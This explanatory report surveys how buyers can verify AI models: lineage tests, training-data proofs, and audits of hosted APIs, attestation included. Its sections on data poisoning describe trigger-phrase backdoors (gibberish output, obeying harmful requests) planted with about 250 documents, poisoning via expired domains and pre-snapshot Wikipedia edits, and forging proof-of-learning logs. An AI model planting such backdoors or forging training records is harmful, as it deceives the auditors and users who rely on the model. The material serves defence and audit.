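The hospital could run this test only if the original model's maker disclosed the order of its training data. Makers may refuse because they fear copyright claims or want to protect their methods. As a compromise, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest publishing the order of only some texts, such as the Wikipedia articles.

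### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's training as continued pretraining, which requires an existing model, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation, after which the company confirmed that it had started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

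Kimi K2.5's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display its name prominently in commercial products that use it. Cursor reportedly earns more than that, and its editor showed only the name Composer 2. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Moonshot initially raised concerns about the licence. Moonshot later congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and described Cursor's use of the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

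Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into its base model, Kimi. That share doesn't measure how much of Composer 2 derives from Kimi, because all the further training started from Kimi's weights. A flaw in Kimi could therefore have survived anywhere in Composer 2, although so much further training may have removed some flaws.

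Leftover references and Cursor's admission, rather than a lineage test, showed that Composer 2 was derived from a Moonshot model. Outsiders couldn't have compared the weights, because Cursor offers Composer 2 only as a service. Moonshot could have tried the training-order test on the model's answers, but nobody has shown that it works after so much further training. Until the admission, a customer with a rule against Chinese models could not have told from the product's name that the rule applied.

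### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Four days later, an account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE by enlarging Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and reusing its weights.

The anonymous paper measured how widely the attention weights, which determine how a model relates tokens to one another, vary within each layer. This gives each model a profile with one value per layer. Zhang (2025) reports that the two models' profiles had a correlation of 0.927. The paper also pointed to a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

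Huawei denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). It also said that it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The paper was later deleted from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

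The copyright notice is weak evidence. Developers often reuse the open-source code that runs another company's model, and licences usually require them to keep the notice. Huawei could have done this and still trained its own weights from scratch.

The correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models score as high. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise. If the attention weights of most models vary more in later layers than in earlier ones, unrelated models will also have high correlations. The paper compared several families of models, but its method reduces millions of weights in each layer to a single value.

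A stronger test was possible because both companies had published their weights. The second version of the test by Zhu and colleagues compares thousands of hidden units per layer and can handle models of different sizes, though it would probably need some adapting for a mixture-of-experts model. The correlation and the copyright notice justify running such a test, but they don't establish that Pangu descended from Qwen.

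### What distillation hides

A developer who distils a model sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model, called the student, to give similar ones. If the student starts from random weights, it contains none of the original's weights. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a student as independent, so their test should not flag it. Cisco's weight comparison should also give it a low score.

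Some student models start from parts of the original. Zhu and colleagues detected a relationship between GPT-2 and its distilled version, DistilGPT2, with a test value of about 10^−63, probably because DistilGPT2's makers started from some of GPT-2's layers. Changing the copied parts too much can remove the trace, as when Cisco's kit failed to recognise a 12-layer model distilled into four narrower layers.

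A test that compares models' answers may detect a distilled model, because it was trained to imitate the original. But the test can't distinguish imitation from fine-tuning, or from training on similar text. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that separately trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Their own training-order test, which they didn't try on distilled models, would probably be weak there, because a distilled model is trained on the original's answers, not on the original's training texts in order.

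A correct finding of no descent could therefore mislead the officer. Suppose the company that offered the hospital its own model had distilled it from a model that gave dangerous advice about a drug. The company's model could have learned the same advice, although a comparison of weights would correctly show no descent. Evidence of the distillation would be in the training data, which would contain the other model's answers.

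## Training data: can anyone prove what a model was trained on?

The company in the last example could show the hospital its training data, but the hospital would still have to check that nothing was missing. Model cards and legally required data summaries have the same weakness, because a buyer can't compare them with the weights. Several research groups have tried to build such a check. It has to catch even small omissions, since a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

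### How little poisoned text is enough

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters.

Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each poisoned document started like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained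 versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The team then measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output. Text was already noticeably garbled at an increase of 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, whereas 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

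The success of two other backdoors also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger accompanied them.

Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, so subtler backdoors may need more documents. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language switch, and the largest model tested was half the size of the hospital's Qwen. Still, the experiments are evidence against the idea that a bigger dataset dilutes the poison.

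Reading a sample of the training data is a poor defence against poisoning. An auditor who read a random 1% of the largest model's documents would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^250) of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. But if ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the sample would be about 1.5 million documents, and the auditor would have to recognize a poisoned one on sight.

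### Data that changes after collection

An attacker can sometimes change the contents of a dataset after its makers have finished it. Many web-scale datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages or images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker can buy expired domains that are still on such a list and put new content at the old addresses. Developers who download the dataset later get the attacker's content instead of the harmless pages the list's makers saw. A signature on the list stays valid because the list itself has not changed.

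The same work describes an attack on datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attacker makes a malicious edit shortly before the snapshot. Volunteers may undo it within minutes, but it remains in the snapshot.

The makers of a list can guard against expired domains by publishing a hash of the content next to each address, so that users can discard whatever doesn't match. Users will lose some good data too, because a website that recompresses an image also changes its hash. Hashes don't help against the snapshot attack, since the malicious text was already there when somebody computed the hash. The people who take the snapshots could guard against that attack by leaving out very recent edits.

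The attack has become more worrying since 2023, because Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs only a few hundred documents. Advice has also moved towards the version and checksum records that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends.

Web pages also change and disappear for innocent reasons. An auditor who downloads the same list two years later will get a different dataset and can't repeat any part of the training. The methods below therefore work only if the developer kept the exact data.

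### Proof-of-learning: checking a log of the run

The owner of a stolen model may need to show who did the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep a log that a verifier can partly repeat. The log lists the data behind each step, so it could also support a claim about training data:

1. The developer saves the weights every k steps. For every step, the log contains the positions of the chosen examples in the dataset, a hash of those examples and the settings.
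2. The developer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier examines the starting weights. If the developer claims to have started from random numbers, a statistical test compares the weights with the claimed distribution. If the developer started from another model, that model needs its own log.
4. The verifier looks for the intervals in which the weights changed most. For each one, the verifier loads the saved weights W_t and repeats the k steps with the logged examples, which gives W′_{t+k}.
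5. The verifier accepts the interval if d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) ≤ δ, where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance.

The tolerance allows for rounding differences between graphics cards, and Jia and colleagues suggest setting it to the average size of a few training updates. Keeping the log mostly requires storage, and a thousand copies of a 54-gigabyte model would take up 54 terabytes.

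Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof of training would take at least as much work as honest training, because running gradient descent backwards from a finished model is hard. That same year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced valid proofs with much less work. Their forger starts with the finished model, invents the earlier checkpoints, and then makes small changes to training examples until a training step on those examples leads from one invented checkpoint to the next. When the verifier repeats the step, the result matches the invented checkpoint.

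A developer who had trained on forbidden data could use this trick to produce a log that listed only permitted data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), by Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the method's inventors, describes further weaknesses. The team concluded that nobody can build a provably robust check without a better theory of how deep learning converges. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version as future work.

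### Making the data determine the order

A proof about training data has to withstand a more determined opponent than a proof of ownership does. Someone who steals a model wants to avoid the cost of training one, so they gain nothing from a forged proof of ownership that costs more than that. But a developer hiding what data it used has already paid for training, and may be willing to spend as much again on a false log.

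Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call their approach proof-of-training-data. It blocks the altered-example trick by deriving the random seed of the run from the dataset:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a random number the developer picks. Anyone can compute the starting weights and the order of the examples from s. If a forger changes one letter in one example, s changes, and so do the starting weights and the whole order. To craft an example for a given step, the forger would have to know the weights at that step, but inserting the crafted example changes the starting weights and the order again.

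The verifier still needs evidence that the run really followed the computed order. Choi and colleagues get it from the same fading memory that the training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues uses. They define memorization as

M(d, W) = (average error of W on texts held out of training) − (error of W on d).

In an honest run, M rises sharply at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d. The verifier samples 1% of the texts in each interval and checks whether M rises at the expected checkpoint. This takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

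The team simulated four kinds of cheating on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights.

| Cheating | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, hiding the second run's early data | Caught, because the weights jump and the later checkpoints have not memorized the earlier texts |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints that lie between two real ones | Caught, because memorization doesn't rise where it should |
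| Subtraction | Lists texts that the model never trained on | Flagged even for small amounts, and repeating the interval can confirm it |
| Addition | Trains on extra texts without listing them | Missed by the memorization test, and visible only if the verifier repeats the right interval |

Adding undeclared text is the kind of cheating that matters most to the hospital, and the verifier can't test for memorization of a text that nobody has named. In the simulations, undeclared text made the weights change more than usual, so the verifier knew where to look. But the smallest addition was about 25 million tokens, or 5% extra text in an interval of about 490 million. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained about a sixtieth of that. Choi and colleagues say their method misses small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

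The developer also has to give the verifier the data, weights and code. The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which Cursor used on a large scale for Composer 2, because the data for it is generated during the run.

### Logging every step

In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program runs beside the training job and logs every step instead of every thousandth. Each entry contains hashes of the batch and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. The program signs the entries and chains them together. It also immediately repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the logged batch produces the logged result.

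The program has to fingerprint all the weights quickly because it does so at every step, so it multiplies each table of weights by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the result. To change the model without changing the fingerprint, a cheater would have to alter a great many weights at once, and repeating the step would probably reveal that. Liu and Sharma also trained a 100-million-weight model to behave differently while keeping the same fingerprint, and the check still detected every change that mattered.

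Undeclared text can enter the run between logged steps or within one. If the developer trains on it between two logged steps, the fingerprint at the end of one entry no longer matches the one at the start of the next. If the developer slips it into a logged step, the program detects it only if it repeats that step. With text hidden in k steps, the chance of catching it is about 1 − 0.99^k, which is 92% for 250 steps and 10% for 10 steps. A poisoner would therefore prefer to pack the documents into a few batches. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning takes more documents when they are tightly packed, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

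Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and two billion weights. For the largest, the program added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. Its log can be used to check either that the run used a particular text or that it didn't.

The weak point is that the program runs on the developer's own machines and holds the key that signs the log. Its code is scrambled to make the key hard to extract, and the security of the fast version depends on the developer being unable to forge, copy or modify the program. An outside intruder may well fail to do this, but a company with a strong reason to lie can take as long as it likes to pick the program apart. The hospital would have to accept the scrambling as a trust root.

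### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For training, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and the weights without disclosing them. The developer then proves that a particular training procedure, applied to the committed data, produced the committed weights. The procedure stays visible, although companies often regard it as a trade secret, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out.

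To make such a proof, the developer rewrites the training run as a very long list of equations. Most of them describe matrix multiplications, in which every result is a sum of products. The sumcheck method lets a verifier confirm a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the developer's reply and a random number from the verifier reduce the claim to one about a sum with half as many terms. A developer who starts from a wrong total has only a tiny chance of passing. For functions that aren't simple arithmetic, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

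Checking a proof of training takes seconds at most, but producing one is very slow. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, it takes just under a second to prove each update to a model with 10 million weights. A later system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image model.

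Training a small adapter is easier to prove than training a whole model, because most weights stay fixed. With *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a developer can prove every part of adapter training, up to the update of the weights, for language models of up to 13 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one such step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, 10,000 steps that would normally take about 40 minutes would take 29 days to prove on a single graphics card.

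None of the representative systems in Xia and colleagues' review proves the full pretraining of a large language model. Both time and memory are problems. Proving one adapter step for a model with seven billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the job fits on one card only because the program processes one layer at a time.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, but doesn't give the size of the underlying model, so the speed is hard to compare. Its more interesting idea is to connect the proof to a list of sources with licences and quotas, such as an upper limit on medical text, so that the developer could prove that a run had respected the limit. But somebody has to label each text as medical or not, and the proof is no more accurate than those labels.

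The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stands for proof of training, but the proof covers neither the training steps nor the training data. A developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. This could help an auditor who wants reliable test results for a secret model, but the hospital would learn nothing directly about where the model's training text came from.

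Secrecy also prevents outsiders from searching the committed data for poison. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer proves that the committed data produced the weights, then answers an auditor's later questions with further proofs. This only partly solves the problem, because the auditor still has to know what to ask.

### Testing a finished model for a text

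An outsider without any of these records can only study the model. Membership inference, which Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced in 2016, tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes it as a game in which one player draws an example either from the training set or from similar data outside it, and the other has to say which. The usual clue is that models predict the examples they trained on a little better.

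The clue is weak in large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper tried one of the strongest known tests on models of 10 million to one billion weights. The test requires training many similar models for comparison, which they did on more than 20 billion tokens. In practical settings, the test's AUC was below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random unused one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

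*Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing tests often flag texts the model never trained on. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that such errors are especially likely for records that closely resemble real training records. They imagine an auditor who uses such a test to convince a judge that a company trained on sensitive records. The company responds by showing that the test also flags similar records the company never had.

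*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains a more basic problem that better tests would not remove. Suppose a test flags a hospital's referral letter as training data. To judge how strong this evidence is, the hospital needs the false-positive rate, which is how often the test would flag the letter if the model had *not* trained on it. Measuring that would mean retraining the model several times without the letter, which is far too expensive and requires the rest of the training data. The hospital can't get the rate by testing other letters, because nobody outside the company knows which of them the model trained on. Letters written after the model's release are certainly unused, but they may differ in other ways, such as mentioning newer drugs.

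Zhang, Das and colleagues identify sound ways to prove that a model trained on a text. One uses canaries, which are random strings that an owner hides in a document before publishing it. The owner could generate 1,000 strings, pick one at random to publish and keep the other 999 secret. If the model never trained on the document, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one the model predicts best, so if it does come first, the p-value is 1/1,000. This requires no retraining, because the owner's random choice determines the false-positive rate. The training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues similarly gets its exact false-positive rate from the developer's random shuffling of the training data.

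The same reasoning could make membership inference work for whole datasets. If the creators of a dataset had published a random half of their texts and kept the rest private, a tester could compare how well the model predicts each half. With 1,000 texts from each half, a model trained on neither would predict the published text better than the private one in about 50% of all pairs, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. A result of 55% would be nearly four standard errors away, even though a difference that small would be almost useless for judging any single text. However, few datasets have a private half, and nobody can add canaries to text that developers have already collected.

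Data extraction, another sound method, means getting a model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word, which it is very unlikely to do by chance.

### "We did not use that dataset"

Suppose a company offers the hospital a language model with 13 billion weights, fine-tuned for medical letters. The hospital's ethics board objects to a public dataset of posts from a patients' forum because the patients never agreed to its publication. The company says it did not use the dataset. The table shows what a favourable result from each method would establish.

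| Method | What the company provides | What a favourable result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | A statement | That the company made the claim |
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, data and settings | Little, because a company can forge the log |
| Proof-of-training-data | The same, with the order set by the data's hash | That the run used the listed data, though a small number of forum posts could still be missing from the list |
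| Training Witnesses | A signed log of every step | That exact copies of the posts were probably not in the run, if the company did not break the signing program |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Commitments and proofs | That the run used only the committed data, which still leaves the company to prove that the posts aren't in it |
| Membership inference | Access to the model | Almost nothing |

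If the company *had* used the dataset, the hospital might find out with far less effort. One long forum post that the model recites word for word would be strong evidence, and the hospital wouldn't need to examine the rest of the training data. The company's denial covers every text in every stage of training, so to prove it, the company has to show that its list of data is complete. This is difficult because most methods are bad at detecting undeclared additions.

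A clean membership test is only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a dataset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test flags a used dataset 20% of the time and an unused one 5% of the time. If the estimated chance of use was 50% before the test, a clean result would lower it only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46%.

Proving that a post is absent from a complete list is the easier part. If the company had sorted the documents by hash before committing to them with a Merkle tree, it could prove this by revealing the entries on either side of where the post's hash would be. With 15 million documents, this takes about 24 hashes for each entry. The hospital's auditor would have to confirm once that the company had sorted the list.

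That search finds only exact copies, so it would miss a quotation on another website or a post with a corrected spelling mistake. A looser search would find some of these, but the hospital and the company would have to agree on how similar two texts must be to count as a match. They would also have to agree on what "use" means, because the company might have trained its model on the answers of another model that was trained on the forum.

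Even an honest company with complete records could probably prove only part of its claim. It started from another developer's open-weight model, and that developer may not have disclosed the training data. The company can account for the texts it added during fine-tuning, but it may not know whether the original model was trained on the forum posts.

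## Hosted software and models: verifying what the buyer never receives

A customer of a hosted model doesn't have a copy of the weights, unlike a company that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model. The customer's programs send text to the provider's servers through an application programming interface (API) and get text back. Software as a service is similar, except that people usually use it through a web browser.

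Suppose the hospital's vendor replaces the scheduling program with a hosted version, and the hospital also pays a provider to run Qwen3.8-27B for translating public leaflets, which contain no patient data. The officer can use the connection's certificate to confirm that the hospital has reached the provider's server, but not to check what is running there. The officer has no file to hash, scan or rebuild. The officer also cannot refuse an update or wait a few days for others to find malware in it, because the provider updates everyone at once. The hospital does get security fixes without having to install them.

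### Changes without notice

Some providers sell dated versions of a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07, but customers can't check which weights the name refers to. A provider can also change the answers without changing the weights, for example by editing the system prompt (instructions that it adds to every request), lowering the numerical precision or moving to different graphics cards.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from 2025. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. In three other incidents, rogue employees or bad updates changed the live system prompt of the Grok chatbot on X.

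None of these changes was meant to save money, but a provider can do so by charging for a large model and answering some or all requests with a smaller or more heavily quantized one.

### Testing which model answers

Asking a model for its name doesn't verify its identity, because a provider can put a false name in the system prompt. Comparing single answers with a local copy's doesn't work either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several services with random sampling switched off, and the answers never matched their local copy's exactly. An auditor therefore has to compare many answers statistically.

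Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the method that later audits started from:

1. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to the API, ten times each, with random sampling on.
2. The auditor does the same with a reference, such as a local copy of the published weights.
3. For each prompt, the auditor compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Call the average count S.
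4. The auditor calculates the maximum mean discrepancy: MMD = S(reference, reference) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(reference, API).
5. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one.

Suppose pairs of reference answers agree at 9 positions on average, pairs of API answers at 13, and mixed pairs at 8. The MMD is then 9 + 13 − 2 × 8 = 6. If both groups came from the same model with the same settings, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

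In simulations, the test detected quantized and watermarked versions of five models with a median probability of 77.4%. (Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the text to mark it as machine-made.) The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider), covering four Llama models at nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

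Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role in the company. Other researchers can repeat the test because the paper's code and data are public.

A failed test doesn't prove that the provider used a cheaper model. Perplexity's answers to the same prompt were more alike than the reference answers were. A lower sampling temperature, which makes answers less random, could also cause this.

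### Honest variation and partial substitution

Providers choose temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeated words, mostly without telling customers, so an auditor who compares every provider with one reference will accuse some honest ones of substituting the model. A dishonest provider may escape detection by using a different model for only some answers. Cai and colleagues found that when an 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test detected the substitution no more often than it would falsely accuse an honest provider.

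Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address both problems for open-weight models, including the hospital's Qwen3.8-27B. Their test needs 200 prompts and one answer to each. A local copy of the model scores each answer:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t under the local copy, Hₜ is the average surprisal expected at that position, and σₜ² is the variance. The auditor looks for the temperature that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. This corrects for most effects of the provider's settings, because they shift all the answers together. Answers from another model still stand out, so the auditor counts those with z above 3. The limit on this count was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, based on runs of the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

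The table shows how often the test caught a provider that answered 10% of requests for Qwen3.8-27B with another model.

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

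An audit cost under 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics card. The test was good at detecting a model from a different family, but much less reliable at detecting the previous release in the same family. It also missed most 4-bit endpoints, so a hospital that paid for full precision might not notice it was getting less. A provider that openly added its own system prompt failed the test 79% to 99% of the time.

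False alarms stayed below 7% at 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest. They classified the endpoints using the providers' own descriptions and a short probe, so a dishonest endpoint wrongly classed as honest would have made the test look better than it is. They work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and wrote their own adapted versions of the rival tests, which caught none of the 10% substitutions.

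One competing test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), also sends each prompt only once. It checks where the API's answer ranks among about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

Sending ordinary prompts, each only once, also makes an audit harder for the provider to spot. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. The hospital could instead use sentences from its own leaflets as prompts.

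When a model acts as an agent, for example by searching a database or booking an appointment, its choice of tools can also help identify it. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses to call in set situations, and distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in its evaluation. That result measures how often the method misses a substitution, not how often it reports one that did not happen.

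### Resellers and gateways

Many customers buy access to closed models such as GPT-5 through an intermediary. Nobody outside the developer has the weights, so auditors use the developer's own API as the reference.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers to recognise 24 models by their answers to 55 questions. For GPT-5, the classifier recognised 97% of answers from the official API. At nine gateways, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and at four of them it was below 75%. One gateway charged 62.8% more than its published prices implied. In five runs of a 25-turn conversation, GPT-4o on the official API always recalled details from the beginning, but through another gateway it recalled them at the end in only one or two runs. That gateway may have truncated the conversation history or used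 a weaker model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 appeared to be running a different model from the one they advertised. Another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's.

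Some of those 11 are unlikely to be attempts to save money. Requests for GPT-4o-mini at one reseller matched the larger GPT-4o, and requests for GPT-5-mini at another matched GPT-5. These mismatches could be routing mistakes or errors in the identification method, which wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model 3% of the time in a trial with known models. Requests for GPT-5 that matched GLM-4, a small open-weight model, are more suspicious.

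A hosted model can pass an identity check and still perform worse than it does on the official API. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly on the official API but only about 37% through all three resellers. It had passed the identity check at two of them. The resellers may have used different settings, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

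### Watching for changes

A customer who wants to know only whether a model has changed can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones, even if the model is closed. Chauvin and colleagues use prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With the temperature at or near zero, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but for these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

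A customer can monitor a hosted model using prompts that don't always produce the same answer. To find them, the customer sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different tokens. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs tested. The customer later repeats these prompts and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. Monitoring costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the returned text.

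Some APIs also return the probability of each token, which is more informative. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports detecting a single step of fine-tuning from one token of output.

Such sensitive tests would also raise alarms after harmless changes, such as a new graphics card or compiler, so the officer would need to repeat the hospital's translation tests to see whether quality had suffered. For the hosted scheduling program, the officer could save some past operating lists and regularly check that the program still schedules them the same way. That would catch a changed rule but not a hidden function that copies patients' names.

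### Remote attestation

Statistical tests infer what is running from its output. Remote attestation uses the hardware to report it directly. It relies on trusted execution environments, which could also make a vendor's private builds checkable. Intel's version for whole virtual machines is called TDX, and AMD has a similar one called SEV-SNP. A check of a hosted model on an Intel server would go roughly as follows:

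1. The provider starts the program that runs the model inside an isolated virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so the provider's other software can't read or alter it.
2. The processor hashes the software that the machine starts with and stores the result, called a measurement, in a protected register. For each component that loads later, the machine extends another register: m_new = H(m_old ∘ H(component)), where ∘ again means joining end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order.
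3. The officer's verification program sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old statement.
4. The virtual machine creates a key pair and requests a quote. This is a signed statement containing the measurements and a hash of the random number and the machine's public key. The signing key has a certificate that leads back to Intel.
5. The verification program checks the signature and the certificates, and whether the processor has the latest security fixes. It then compares the measurements with the values for the software that the officer expects.
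6. The hospital encrypts its requests so that only the holder of the machine's private key can read them.

Language models run mostly on graphics cards, which need their own attestation. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards support this. Each card measures its own firmware and signs a report with a private key that NVIDIA has certified. The software in the virtual machine checks the report before sending the card any weights, and encrypts its traffic with the card. The officer can ask for the card's report too, or rely on the virtual machine's check, since the quote identifies the software that performed the check.

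### What the quote says about the weights

The weights are usually too large to include in the software the machine starts with, so they load later from storage. The quote covers them only if the measured program hashes them and extends a register with the result. The officer could then compare that hash with the one Alibaba published. For a quantized copy, the program would have to convert the original weights inside the virtual machine, or the officer would need a separate record of the conversion.

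For a closed model, the officer has no published file to compare, but can save the hash and check whether it changes. The hospital can't force the provider to keep the old version, but it can stop sending requests when the hash changes, which restores part of the control it had when it received files.

The program also has to use the weights it hashed and not forward requests to another machine. The officer can confirm this only if someone has reviewed the program's source code and connected that code to the measurement through a reproducible or attestable build. Even then, attestation doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor or what data its makers trained it on.

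Sharif proposes signing every reply. The signature would cover hashes of the prompt, the reply and the weights, so a customer could later prove which model the provider claimed to have used. The draft puts the signing key and the hardware attestation quote in the same record, but doesn't require the quote to cover the key. If the quote doesn't cover the key, a provider could attach a genuine quote to a key kept outside that hardware and sign anything with it.

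### Costs and trust roots

Cai and colleagues measured how much attested hardware slows an eight-billion-weight Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 card. With 64 simultaneous requests, the card produced 943 tokens a second in protected mode and 971 without it, a loss of 2.9%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%. The wait for the first token grew by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. Models spread over several cards may slow down more, because the cards must also protect the data they exchange.

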